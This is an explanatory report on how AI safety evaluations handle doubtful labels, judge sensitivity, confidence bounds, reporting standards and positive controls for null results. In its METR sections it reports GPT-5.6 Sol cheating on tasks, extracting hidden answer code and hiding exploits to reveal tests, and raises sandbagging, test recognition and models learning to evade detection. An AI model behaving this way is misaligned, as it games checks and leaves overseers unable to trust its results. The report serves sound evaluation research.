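| Count all 30 as clean | 0 of 400 | 0.75% |
| Drop the timeouts and trust the judge | 0 of 382 | 0.78% |
| Drop all 30 | 0 of 370 | 0.81% |
| Count all 30 as sabotage | 30 of 400 | 10.0% |

The top three treatments all seem to show a rate below 1%. Dropping the doubtful runs assumes that they resemble the others. They might not, because sabotage may take extra steps, so a model that attempts it could be more likely to run out of time. Dropping these runs may therefore be less cautious than it looks, even though the smaller sample raises the bound slightly.

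Sampling error comes after the two totals because it is the only part of the uncertainty that more runs reduce. With 4,000 runs and the same proportion of doubtful ones, the observed rate would still lie between 0% and 7.5%. The worst-case upper bound would fall from 10.0% to 8.2%, and further runs could not bring it below 7.5%.

The worst case is often unlikely, so it helps to report how bad the doubtful runs would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, recommend this for content moderation. In their example, a platform removes a million posts and aims to be wrong about at most 3% of them, but later reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. Some of those reversals may be mistakes, but the platform has still missed its target unless more than 36.2% of them are, and readers can judge whether that is plausible.

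How much the 30 doubtful runs matter depends on the claim being made. For the 400 runs, a claim that the sabotage rate is below 5% holds as long as no more than 12 of the 30 contain sabotage, but a claim that it is below 1% fails if even one does.

The evaluator can narrow the range by having people read the 12 runs that the unvalidated judge labelled. They could also resume some of the 18 timed-out runs with a longer limit, to test the assumption that unfinished runs are as clean as finished ones. If six of the 18, chosen at random, finish cleanly, up to five of the others could still contain sabotage, at 95% confidence. Those five would put the observed rate at 1.25%, even if people find the judge's 12 runs clean. Resuming all 18 would show how many contain sabotage.

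The cautious way to count a disputed or unusable label depends on the claim. In *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation*, Jayraj, Sahoo and Mittla (2026) wanted a similarity score above which two questions from the AskUbuntu forum could be treated as having the same meaning. Two language models labelled pairs of questions, and nobody reviewed the labels. A pair counted as a match only if both models gave valid answers and called it a match. Pairs with disagreements or unusable answers stayed in the denominator as non-matches.

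The researchers required a match rate of at least 95%. The best cut-off reached 40%, so they didn't run the study that depended on having a suitable cut-off. Counting doubtful pairs as non-matches was cautious because they wanted to claim that the pairs matched. The same rule would have been far too lenient for a claim that the forum contains no duplicates, and Jayraj and colleagues say that their result does not show that there are none.

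### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, June 2026) reports that METR detected cheating more often in this OpenAI model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. On another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass.

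A run in which the model cheated has a conditional label, because a passing answer counts as a success only if it doesn't matter how the model got it. The run also doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
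| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and the last is far beyond the range in which it trusts its set of tasks. If it had published only the result of its standard method, readers would have taken 40 hours as a reasonable upper limit. Discarding the runs with cheating gives an estimate of 71 hours. The interval of 5 to 40 hours accounts for sampling error but not for how cheating is treated.

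Discarding the runs left METR without any data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for estimating a long time horizon. This is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

The range from 11.3 to over 270 hours accounts only for the cheating that METR detected. Undetected cheating counts as success however METR treats the cheating it detects, so if METR missed any, 11.3 hours is too high an estimate of what the model can do honestly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes improvements to the automated monitors it uses to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance.

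Counting cheating as failure is cautious when claiming that a model is useful for long tasks, but when claiming that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, the cautious choice is to count cheating as success. The test then provides no usable upper limit. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks could narrow the range. METR believes that prompts and instruction wording can also affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might help too.

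### Adding up categories

Most safety reports cover several kinds of harm, and a total can hide a problem in one of them. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 independent trials in each of ten categories, with a judge that misses nothing, and finds no harmful replies. The upper bound on the rate of harmful replies depends on whether the claim is about all ten categories together or a single category.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Upper bound on the rate |
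|---|---|
| The rate in a single category | 0.99% |
| The rates in all ten categories, with all ten bounds holding together | 1.75% |
| The average rate over the ten categories | 0.10% |

Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. If the categories are independent, the chance that at least one of ten bounds is wrong can reach 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% equally among the bounds, leaving 0.5% for each, and 300 clean trials then give a bound of 1 − 0.005^(1/300), or 1.75%. Bringing all ten bounds below 1% takes 528 clean trials per category instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive this correction, and another based on the work of the statistician R. J. Simes, for evaluators who test several capabilities at once.

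The evaluator doesn't need the correction if they decide in advance to make only one claim, that every category is below 1%, and to make it only if all ten are clean. If any category had a true rate of 1%, it would come back clean only 4.9% of the time, so the chance of making the claim wrongly is below 5%. The correction is necessary when some categories fail and the evaluator wants to list those that passed, because each unsafe category then has its own chance of getting onto the list by luck.

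The 0.10% bound treats all 3,000 trials as one sample, so it limits only the average rate across the ten categories. That average would also be about 0.1% if nine categories had a rate of zero and the tenth had a rate of 1%. It matches the rate in real use only if requests are spread evenly over the categories. If half of them fell into the tenth, the model would give harmful replies to 0.5% of all requests, five times the pooled bound.

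Real categories can differ this much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In a breakdown by kind of work, they succeeded in 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs and 25% of those involving writing code for the systems that run finished models. A developer who wanted to know whether agents could take over the monitoring would learn little from the overall rate.

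Doubtful labels can also cluster in one category. If the 400 runs in the earlier example came from ten categories of 40 and all 30 doubtful runs belonged to one of them, the overall range would still be 0% to 7.5%, but the range for that category would be 0% to 75%. Timeouts are especially likely to cluster, since long tasks run out of time more often than short ones.

Dividing the results into more categories also makes false alarms more likely. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if a check has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in each category and the categories are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 39.7% over 20 categories and 92.0% over 100. Evaluators should therefore decide before the test how many categories they will examine and how they will follow up an alarm. Otherwise, they may get used to dismissing alarms, including real ones.

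### When one judge labels every category

The Bonferroni correction allows for bad luck in any of the ten samples, even if the samples are related, but it doesn't correct for wrong labels. When one judge labels every category, the same weakness can affect all of them, or the judge's average performance can hide a serious weakness in one category.

Suppose a judge catches 98% of harmful replies in nine categories and none in the tenth. Its sensitivity is 88% on a calibration set with equal numbers from each category. Dividing each category's upper bound by 0.88 would raise it from 0.99% to about 1.1%. That correction is wrong for the tenth category, where 300 clean labels from this judge provide no evidence about the rate of harmful replies.

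Agarwal and colleagues similarly point out that, in moderation, an error rate measured over many categories together limits only their average error rate. For a single category, evaluators need to measure the error rate separately, justify assuming that the categories are alike, or use a cautious worst-case value, and they should state which they did.

Shared errors do not average out either, and the design effect used earlier for families of prompts applies to them too. Suppose the error in each of ten category estimates has a standard deviation of one percentage point. The error in their average then has a standard deviation of 0.32 points if the errors are independent, 0.74 points if their correlation is 0.5, and one point, the same as for a single category, if they are identical.

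Shared errors can affect METR's time horizons in a similar way. METR estimates how long each task takes people by averaging the times of those who succeeded, and its analysis treats that estimate as exact. Sometimes only a few people tried the task, or none succeeded and METR had to use a rough estimate. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through to the final figures, the models' confidence intervals widened by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people moved the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

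The estimated doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. Likewise, a judge with a stable error can be good enough for comparing models but misleading about how often any of them causes harm.

An independent check may also share the judge's errors. On a platform, the people who audit removals and those who decide appeals often use the same rulebook and training as the system they are checking. Agarwal and colleagues point out that if all of them misread a policy in the same way, the audit will overstate the platform's accuracy and fewer appeals will succeed, so neither the audit nor the number of reversals will reveal the mistake. They suggest a more varied group of evaluators, adversarial test cases and fresh test data, which reduce the problem but don't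 remove it.

### Unexamined is not clean

Agarwal and colleagues check whether the removals that a platform reverses on appeal are enough on their own to exceed the error rate it promised. They do this separately for each slice, such as one policy area in one language and market. If the reversals exceed that rate, the platform has missed its target. Otherwise, the check gives no information about the platform's performance, because many people whose posts it wrongly removes never appeal. Agarwal and colleagues therefore call a slice without a finding "unexamined, not clean".

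They also separate slices where the check found nothing from slices where it could never have found anything. Suppose a platform promises to be wrong about at most 3% of removals, but users can appeal only 2% of them. Even if every appeal succeeded, only 2% of removals would be reversed, so the check could not show that the platform had exceeded its 3% limit, and the result for that slice is uninformative. The platform has to set the rule for calling a slice uninformative before anyone extracts the data, and publish it with the results. Labelling slices this way also discourages platforms from choosing an easy target, because a higher error allowance makes more slices uninformative. The paper is theoretical, and nobody has yet tried the method on a platform's records.

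The rule is stricter than most AI evaluations need. Complaints come from whoever chooses to complain, so their absence can't show that a system works well. But an evaluator who samples cases at random and knows the judge's sensitivity can use a clean result to put an upper bound on the rate of harm. Calling a category clean then means only that any harm in the sampled population is rarer than that bound.

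Categories that do not meet these conditions remain unexamined, even if the evaluator ran some tests in them. For a claim that the rate is below 1%, this includes every category with fewer than 299 trials and every category in which the judge failed its positive control. An evaluator can identify the categories that are too small before running any trials.

A drop in findings is ambiguous for the same reason. Agarwal and colleagues note that a platform can reduce its reversals just by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any wrongful removals. METR makes a similar argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this behaviour, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If future models show much less of it, METR may become more concerned, since the models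 might have learned to avoid detection. Telling whether a model misbehaves less or hides it better would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside evaluators do not have in an ordinary test before release.

### What an overall verdict inherits

A conclusion is subject to every condition that its supporting results depend on. Suppose a developer concludes that a model is safe to release because it passed tests in ten categories. If one of those passes depends on the assumption that the model was trying, so does the overall conclusion. The nine better-supported results can't make up for it, because the developer claims that the model is safe in all ten categories.

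An evaluator can test whether a conclusion depends on a doubtful label by reversing the label and recalculating. Suppose the claim is that the rate of sabotage in the 400 runs is below 5%, and the evaluator has resumed the 18 timeouts and found them clean. Even if all 12 runs labeled by the unvalidated judge contain sabotage, the upper bound on the rate is 4.8%. The claim doesn't depend on the judge, so the evaluator can drop that condition. A claim that the rate is below 1% would still need it.

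A single confirmed act of sabotage is still evidence of a problem, whatever happened in the runs that timed out, but a conclusion of safety can depend on thousands of labels and several assumptions about them. If that conclusion requires three independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 73%.

Some conditions apply to every label. If the model recognised the whole evaluation as a test, resolving every label against the claim would give an uninformative range of 0% to 100%. The evaluator then has to attach the condition to the conclusion and test it separately.

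METR reached a conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol even without a robust time horizon. It did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion therefore depends on OpenAI's scores being accurate and on the model having followed the trend, not on how METR treated the cheating in its own tests. The trend is the weaker support, because one purpose of testing a new model is to find out whether it has departed from the trend.

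## What reporting standards ask for, and whether proof of sensitivity should be required

METR wrote down what its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol depends on, so readers can see it. When a developer reports only that its model passed, outsiders can't tell which assumptions the result rests on. Several groups have therefore drawn up standards for evaluation reports. In these standards, the groups ask for much of what a reader needs to weigh a negative result, but they rarely ask explicitly for proof that the evaluation could have detected the effect it was testing for.

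### STREAM and Evaluation Cards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. This first version, released in August 2025, followed consultation with 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. A report scores one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each one where it gives only the minimum. Six of the criteria matter most for negative results.

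| Subject of the criterion | What the report should state | What readers may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling a capability in or out | Which scores would be strong evidence either way, and when the evaluators chose them | Whether a capable model would have scored above the line |
| Automated judge | Whether anyone compared it with people or another judge, and how well they agreed | How many correct or harmful answers it misses |
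| Safeguards | Which were active, and how hard the testers tried to get around them | Whether a better attack would have worked |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, scaffolding and limits on computing time | Whether another method would have raised the score |
| Uncertainty | An interval and the number of runs | The smallest effect the test could detect |
| Falsification | Which results would have changed the conclusion | Whether the test could have produced them |

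The criterion on ruling capabilities out comes closest to a rule about negative findings. It requires a report to explain "the degree to which each evaluation can show that a model lacks (or possesses)" a worrying capability. In an invented example, the evaluators decide beforehand that a score below 60% will rule out expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. Novices with a science background score 60%, and the multiple-choice questions are probably easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores below that presumably lacks the skill. But a model could also score below 60% because it refused many of the questions or was sandbagging.

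None of the 28 criteria includes a positive control. The nearest equivalent is the human baseline. If experts known to have a skill do well on a test, its questions and answer key can detect that skill. But the experts take the test without the prompting and software used for a model, so their success doesn't show that the evaluators would have drawn the same skill out of a model.

McCaslin and colleagues deliberately limited the standard to the quality of reporting. A developer can meet it with a badly flawed evaluation if readers get enough information to notice the flaws. A developer can even get full credit on judge validation without validating the judge, by briefly explaining why it didn't. The criteria don't cover uplift studies, but an appendix recommends that researchers make clear what their uplift study did and didn't have the power to show.

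Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, were more worried about standards going unused. They note that developers have seldom used forms they must fill in by hand, so the researchers built a system that assembles a record of each evaluation from existing public sources. The framework behind it draws on 52 papers and covers an evaluation from design to publication, including validity, scoring, baselines and contamination.

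No field on a card is compulsory. The cards cover only items likely to appear in published documents, while pilot runs and commitments made before testing go in separate preregistration systems. An evaluator who ran a control and never mentioned it would look the same on a card as one who ran none. The cards are still useful because they show readers which basic information is missing.

### The EU Code and guidance for outside testers

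European rules go beyond reporting. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may comply in other ways, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026.

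Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the elicitation rule as requiring developers to use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and that match what potential attackers could do. Barnett and Thiergart set a similar condition for trusting a negative result about human misuse, that evaluators be better than attackers at elicitation.

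The requirement for internal validity could extend to sensitivity. If a judge can't recognise harmful replies, a count of zero harmful replies is an artefact of the method, and a regulator could reasonably ask the developer to rule that out with a positive control. A developer could argue that a careful design and a thorough description of it are enough, but an evaluation can look careful on paper while its judge misses every harmful reply.

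The Code also requires developers to bring in qualified outside evaluators and give them adequate access, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains. This can include access to a model's activations, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, which could let outsiders run some of the controls themselves. Developers are exempt if they can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts, or if the model has already been shown to be comparably safe to an earlier one. If the test that cleared the earlier model could not have found the problem, this second exemption could leave it undetected in both models.

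METR's (2025) example of a company safety framework, based partly on the Code, adds appropriate safety margins. A margin helps when a test modestly understates a capability, but it can't correct for a test that detects nothing, because doubling a score of zero still gives zero.

*Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more practical advice to outside evaluators who run automated tests. The Network's members include the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance recommends that evaluators experiment with elicitation, use power analysis where possible to choose the number of test items, and check automated judges against human judgments on a representative sample. It also recommends comparing early results with published scores for the same model and investigating any large gap. This comparison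 is a simple positive control, because an evaluator who can't reproduce a known high score has probably set something up wrongly.

The Network also recommends separating the items used to improve prompts from those used for the final result. It suggests using 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final run. With 520 prompts, that leaves 104 to 156 for the final run. A clean result would then show only that the rate of harmful replies is below 2.8% with 104 prompts, or 1.9% with 156. A claim about a 1% rate needs 299 prompts in the final run, so the evaluator would have to start with about 1,000 to 1,500. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, so evaluators testing for rare harms should first reserve enough prompts for the final run and tune on the rest.

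The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, including what an evaluator can claim from a clean one. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, uplift, and how models tend to behave, though these tests produce many of the negative findings that developers cite. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) includes uplift studies, but its practices are only suggestions.

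### What medical standards ask for

McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT, the main standard for reporting clinical trials, as a precedent for their own standard. CONSORT has an extension for trials that aim to show that a treatment is no worse than an established one. Under it, researchers should state the margin within which they count a treatment as "no worse", and whether the patients, established treatment and outcomes resemble those in the trials that first showed the established treatment to work. If the trials are similar in these ways, readers have some reason to believe the new one could have told an effective treatment from an ineffective one.

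An AI evaluator could report the same kind of evidence. If the prompts, elicitation and judge had already identified an earlier model known to be harmful, the evaluator would describe that test in the report and list everything that had changed since.

STARD, the medical standard for studies of diagnostic tests, asks for a table comparing the test's results with those of a trusted reference method, estimates of accuracy with their precision, and an account of how the researchers handled missing or inconclusive results. For judges, STREAM asks only for a measure of agreement such as Cohen's kappa, which doesn't show how many harmful replies a judge misses. A full table of the judge's hits, misses and false alarms would let readers correct the reported rate of harmful replies.

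Neither medical standard requires a control. A researcher could follow the CONSORT extension by stating that no earlier trial supports the comparison. The pressure to do better comes from the drug regulator, which can reject the application.

### What reviews of published reports found

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025. They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available.

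For 16 of the 23 applicable criteria, at least one report met the criterion in part or in full. No report met the other seven. No report gave an example question, described the elicitation in full, or specified what results would have changed its conclusion about the model's capabilities. Google DeepMind's best-documented evaluation met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least in part, compared with 11 of 23 for Anthropic's. All three reviewers had helped to write STREAM, and they accept that others might grade some items differently. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them.

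One of their examples is a negative result that probably came from the test itself. OpenAI found no difference between o3 and the earlier model o1 on a set of virology questions that each asked for a single correct answer. Both models scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran them on a harder version in which they had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. SecureBio recommended the harder format only after OpenAI had published its report, but a reader who saw only the two equal scores could easily have concluded that o3 knew no more virology than o1.

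The Gemini report compared the model with other Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. On one test, the experts had taken a harder version. Such scores make it hard to use these tests to rule out that the model could help someone make a weapon, though they don't prove that it could.

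Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, and OpenAI had set indicative thresholds internally. But Reed and colleagues could not find what combination of results would have put the model in a higher risk category. Without this, readers can't tell whether any plausible set of results would have counted against safety.

Kaur's preliminary review, published in July 2026, covered nine public disclosures. Only one result came with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the disclosures included information on how strongly the trials were related. Readers therefore usually lacked the figures to calculate even a simple upper bound, let alone one that accounts for families of similar prompts.

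It is unclear whether the system cards of 2026 are better. Kaur's nine documents include the one for Claude 2, a model from 2023. Reed and colleagues covered only spring 2025, though they had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. The broadest recent evidence comes from Reuel and colleagues, who applied their cards to about 102,000 results. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported the same evaluation, the outside groups had given 16.6% of these settings and the developers 0.0%.

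Only 1.8% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from more than one party. When several organisations reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half the cases. These figures cover benchmarks of every kind, so they are weak evidence about dangerous-capability tests, but they suggest that outside checks are rare and that the missing settings matter.

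Critics whom McCaslin and colleagues cite also complain that readers often can't tell why a score is low. The model may lack the ability, the evaluators may have failed to bring it out, or the safeguards may have blocked it without anyone trying hard to get past them. Researchers at FAR.AI argued in 2025 that developers should report results from before and after adding safeguards. The pre-safeguard results then serve as a positive control for the prompts and the judge.

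A model is sometimes less capable without its safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the training that removed refusals also damaged the model.

### Three positions

The strict position is that nobody should make a negative safety claim without showing that the evaluation could have detected the effect. Kaur comes close, arguing that a null result can't be weighed at all unless the evaluator has measured the test's success rate on a positive control. But Kaur also lets evaluators report an upper bound from a test of any size, and that bound assumes the judge misses nothing. The FDA's guidance on drug trials is also close to the strict position, but it makes an exception for well-documented designs.

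In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulation should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. They argue that development should stop if the justification is inadequate, a much heavier penalty than losing one sentence in a report. They don't insist on a positive control, so a developer could justify the assumption another way.

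Others would require only disclosure. Evaluators could publish any negative result as long as they explained what they did and what they did not show. STREAM and Evaluation Cards take this approach. McCaslin and colleagues wanted STREAM to add little to the work of a rigorous evaluation, and they expect to revise it as the science matures. A fixed rule could also lock in today's methods, which may turn out to be poor.

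Disclosure works only if readers act on what they learn. An expert who reads that nobody validated the judge will discount the result, but a journalist or an official may read only the summary. Agarwal and colleagues partly remedy this by calling a category "unexamined, not clean", which puts the limitation in the verdict itself.

A graded rule would require more proof when a mistake could do more harm. Kaur's method for choosing a standard of evidence already works this way. The EU Code also varies its requirements, for example by exempting models of proven comparable safety from outside evaluation. STREAM has a mild version, which lets developers skip the details about thresholds if they say that their safety assessment doesn't rely on the evaluation.

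A calculation supports the graded rule. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable. A dangerous model would give harmful replies to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to none. The instrument either works perfectly or detects nothing, and nobody has checked which. The table shows how much the regulator learns from a clean result.

| Chance that the instrument is blind | Probability of danger after 520 clean replies | Lowest probability that more clean replies could reach |
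|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 16.7% |

If there is a 5% chance that the instrument cannot detect the problem, extra prompts add almost no evidence, because the doubt about the instrument is now much larger than the doubt about sample size. A regulator who wants a clean result to cut the odds of danger tenfold can tolerate a chance of nearly 10%. One who wants a hundredfold cut needs the chance to be below 1%, however large the test, and few untested judges deserve that much trust.

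### Objections to requiring proof

Some behaviours have no known positive, as Souly and colleagues found with sabotage of safety research. Evaluators can often plant a case instead, by training a model organism or writing a transcript that contains the behaviour, though success on planted cases may not carry over to natural ones. If they can't plant a case, the strict rule stops them from claiming that the behaviour is absent or rare, but they can still report that they looked for it and did not see it.

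This reply is less satisfying for a regulator who has to decide anyway. Barring weak evidence doesn't produce better evidence, and the same objection would apply to every company's model. The regulator would have to treat the evaluation as inconclusive and rely on other protections, such as a limited release that the company can reverse.

Building the positive control can also be dangerous. The obvious control for a test of biological weapons skills is a model that has those skills, and someone could steal it. The danger depends on what the control has to contain. To test whether prompts and a judge can reveal harmful replies, a developer can often use an existing version of its model from before it added safeguards. To test a judge alone, a few dozen harmful texts in secure storage are enough. Laboratory trials can use harmless stand-ins, as Hong and colleagues did.

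The objection is strongest when the model under test may lack the capability, because then the evaluators could get a positive control only by training a model on dangerous material. Requiring every company to do this would be unreasonable. A government institute could keep one reference model and run companies' tests on it, or evaluators could check the test with human experts and use a harmless skill of similar difficulty to check the elicitation. STREAM already lets developers withhold sensitive details if an independent third party has seen them and vouches for the work in the report. The same arrangement would suit a secret control.

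Proving sensitivity also takes time. McCaslin and colleagues note that safety teams have sometimes had only days or hours to consider results before a release. If a control takes a month to build, a company may run fewer tests or finish them after the model is already in use. But teams can do most of the work on the prompts, judge and planted cases before the new model exists. The only steps that have to wait are building controls from the model under test and briefly checking that the frozen instrument still runs properly on it.

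Cost is a better argument against applying one rule to everything. A university team might not be able to afford a human trial with an extra group to prove its sensitivity, but almost anyone can test a judge on 30 known harmful replies. The Network acknowledges that outside evaluators often lack resources, and says that what they should prioritize is still an open question. For those who have run no controls, the table suggests starting with a few planted cases of the right kind, which will usually improve the evidence more than another thousand prompts.

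Mandatory positive controls might also give false comfort. A company that must include one has an incentive to choose a case as easy as Ferrara's specially trained model. Kaur concedes that treating any positive control as a valid stand-in for the real problem is itself an assumption.

For this reason, a useful rule would require evaluators to report a detection rate at the threshold of concern. If the claim is that a model gives harmful replies to fewer than 1% of prompts, the evaluator should show how often the whole procedure detects a model that gives them to 1%. This test should use planted harmful replies in the forms that the prompts are likely to produce. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial compliance with STREAM in a similar way, by replacing vague questions with specific ones. A regulator or third party could also choose the planted replies and keep them secret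 until the evaluator has finalized the procedure.

Finally, a strict rule could discourage evaluators from publishing null results. If they have to withhold every null that lacks a good control, the public record will overrepresent alarming findings, and others will waste time repeating tests that already found nothing. Companies have a commercial reason to publish reassuring results about their own models, so the first to stop publishing nulls would probably be independent researchers with small budgets.

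This is a good objection to a ban on publication, but the rule can instead limit what the evaluator claims. The evaluator who sent the 520 prompts and never tested the judge could still publish the prompts, the replies and the count of zero. They couldn't say the rate is below 1%, and a regulator would give the zero no weight in a decision to release the model. If someone later tested the judge on known cases, they could rescore the published replies and might support the stronger claim without running the model again.

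## Writing up null findings and untested controls

An evaluator who can't yet claim that the rate is below 1% still has to report on the 520 prompts. The wording depends on the kind of result.

### Negative, inconclusive or invalid

The evaluator should first check that the instrument passed every check the claim depends on. If it didn't, the result is invalid, however low the count. If it did, the evaluator compares the upper bound, corrected for the instrument's misses, with the threshold of concern. The result is negative if the bound is below the threshold, because the data then rule out an effect as large as the threshold. Otherwise it is inconclusive.

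A result is also inconclusive if nobody checked whether the evaluation could detect the problem. The report should give the reason a result is inconclusive, because the remedy depends on it. An evaluator who ran too few trials needs more data, while one who didn't check the judge may only need to spend an afternoon testing it on replies known to be harmful.

It helps to fix the order of these questions in advance. Panossian (2026) did this in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* because a corrupted run produces numbers that look like a null result, and someone who has already seen them may be tempted to call the fault cosmetic.

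Apollo Research, an outside tester, gave a good example of an inconclusive report before Claude Opus 4.6 was released. According to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing of the model, but its output often included remarks that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without many more experiments. If Apollo had published only the first finding, readers would have found it reassuring.

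### The fields to report

Kaur's template has 22 fields, which the evaluator fills in once for each model and category of harm. The table below keeps the most useful fields and adds the tested system, exclusions and the judge's false alarms. The entries describe an invented run of the 520 prompts, with controls that passed. A result counts as low-stakes here if nobody will use it to release a model or relax a safeguard.

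| Field | Entry for the 520 prompts | In a low-stakes report |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and threshold | Fewer than 1% of replies are harmful; threshold set before the test | Essential |
| System tested | Model version, settings and active safeguards | Essential |
| Trial unit | One reply to one prompt | Essential |
| Exact counts | 0 flagged out of 520 | Essential |
| Exclusions | None | Essential |
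| Elicitation | Fixed list of single requests, with no attempt to improve them | One sentence is enough |
| Detection rate on positive controls | 30 of 30 | Essential, even if the entry is "not run" |
| Judge's false alarms | 0 of 100 harmless replies | Optional if the count is zero |
| Dependence between trials | Assumed independent | Optional |
| Upper bound | 0.80%, corrected for possible misses | Optional |
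| Conditions | The model did not behave better because it recognised a test | Essential |
| Claim licensed | The rate is below 1% for single English requests like these | Essential |

Fields are optional if readers can work them out or do without them. For example, a report that gives "0 of 520" can omit a simple upper bound because readers can calculate it, but they can't recover the counts from "no harmful replies observed". Exclusions are essential because knowing about 30 discarded runs can change a reader's conclusion.

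Kaur seems optimistic in writing that laboratories already hold the data for the whole template. They would need new experiments to fill in some fields, such as how consistently the model behaves when someone rewords a request, or how far the test prompts are from each kind of real use.

Readers will quote the last row of the table. Kaur's rule is to make the strongest claim that the design supports. For harms too rare for any feasible test to detect, Kaur wants the laboratory to say that a null result can't certify the model and to name the other evidence it relies on.

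The evaluator can also list the conclusions that readers should not draw, as Reuel and colleagues suggest in their framework. For the 520 prompts, these would include any claim about other languages or long conversations.

The elicitation field needs the most detail when the claim is about what a model can do. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* mentions research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five to twenty times would have. The institute gives its researchers a checklist that includes setting a baseline, choosing the type of analysis, running a pilot, and finding and fixing egregious failures. They record positive and negative results in the same format so colleagues can see what others have already tried.

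A useful entry for a hacking test might read: "The model solved 0 of 40 tasks with the baseline prompt and 0 of 40 with the best of six agent designs. We did not try further training." A reader could then repeat the work or start with the method the evaluators left out.

### A status for every control

Before writing the conclusion, the evaluator should list every control that the claim needs and give each one a status.

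| Status | What happened | What the conclusion can say |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | The frozen instrument detected enough known cases of the kind in the claim | The upper bound, corrected for the detection rate |
| Failed | It detected fewer than a minimum set in advance | Nothing about the rate, because the result is invalid |
| Run on unlike cases | It detected known cases of another kind, such as replies in another language | The bound for the kind tested, and what would follow elsewhere if the detection rate carried over |
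| Not run | The evaluator could have run the control but didn't | The count, and the detection rate that the claim would need |
| Not possible | No known case exists, or making one would be too dangerous | The same as for "not run", with the reason |

The last two statuses justify the same conclusion, because a good reason for lacking a control may excuse the evaluator but doesn't make the instrument more likely to work.

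A failed control matters only to the claims that depend on it. Suppose the judge caught all the known harmful replies but also flagged 5% of harmless ones. False alarms don't weaken an upper bound, but this judge should have flagged about 26 of 520 harmless replies. A count of zero would be almost impossible, so an evaluator who gets one should check whether the judge was running properly during the real test.

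Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how to report a null finding separately from a claim about the assessment's ability to detect a problem. According to METR's review (2026), Anthropic claimed that its assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and separately that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from that assessment. Readers can accept the first claim and still ask which controls support the second.

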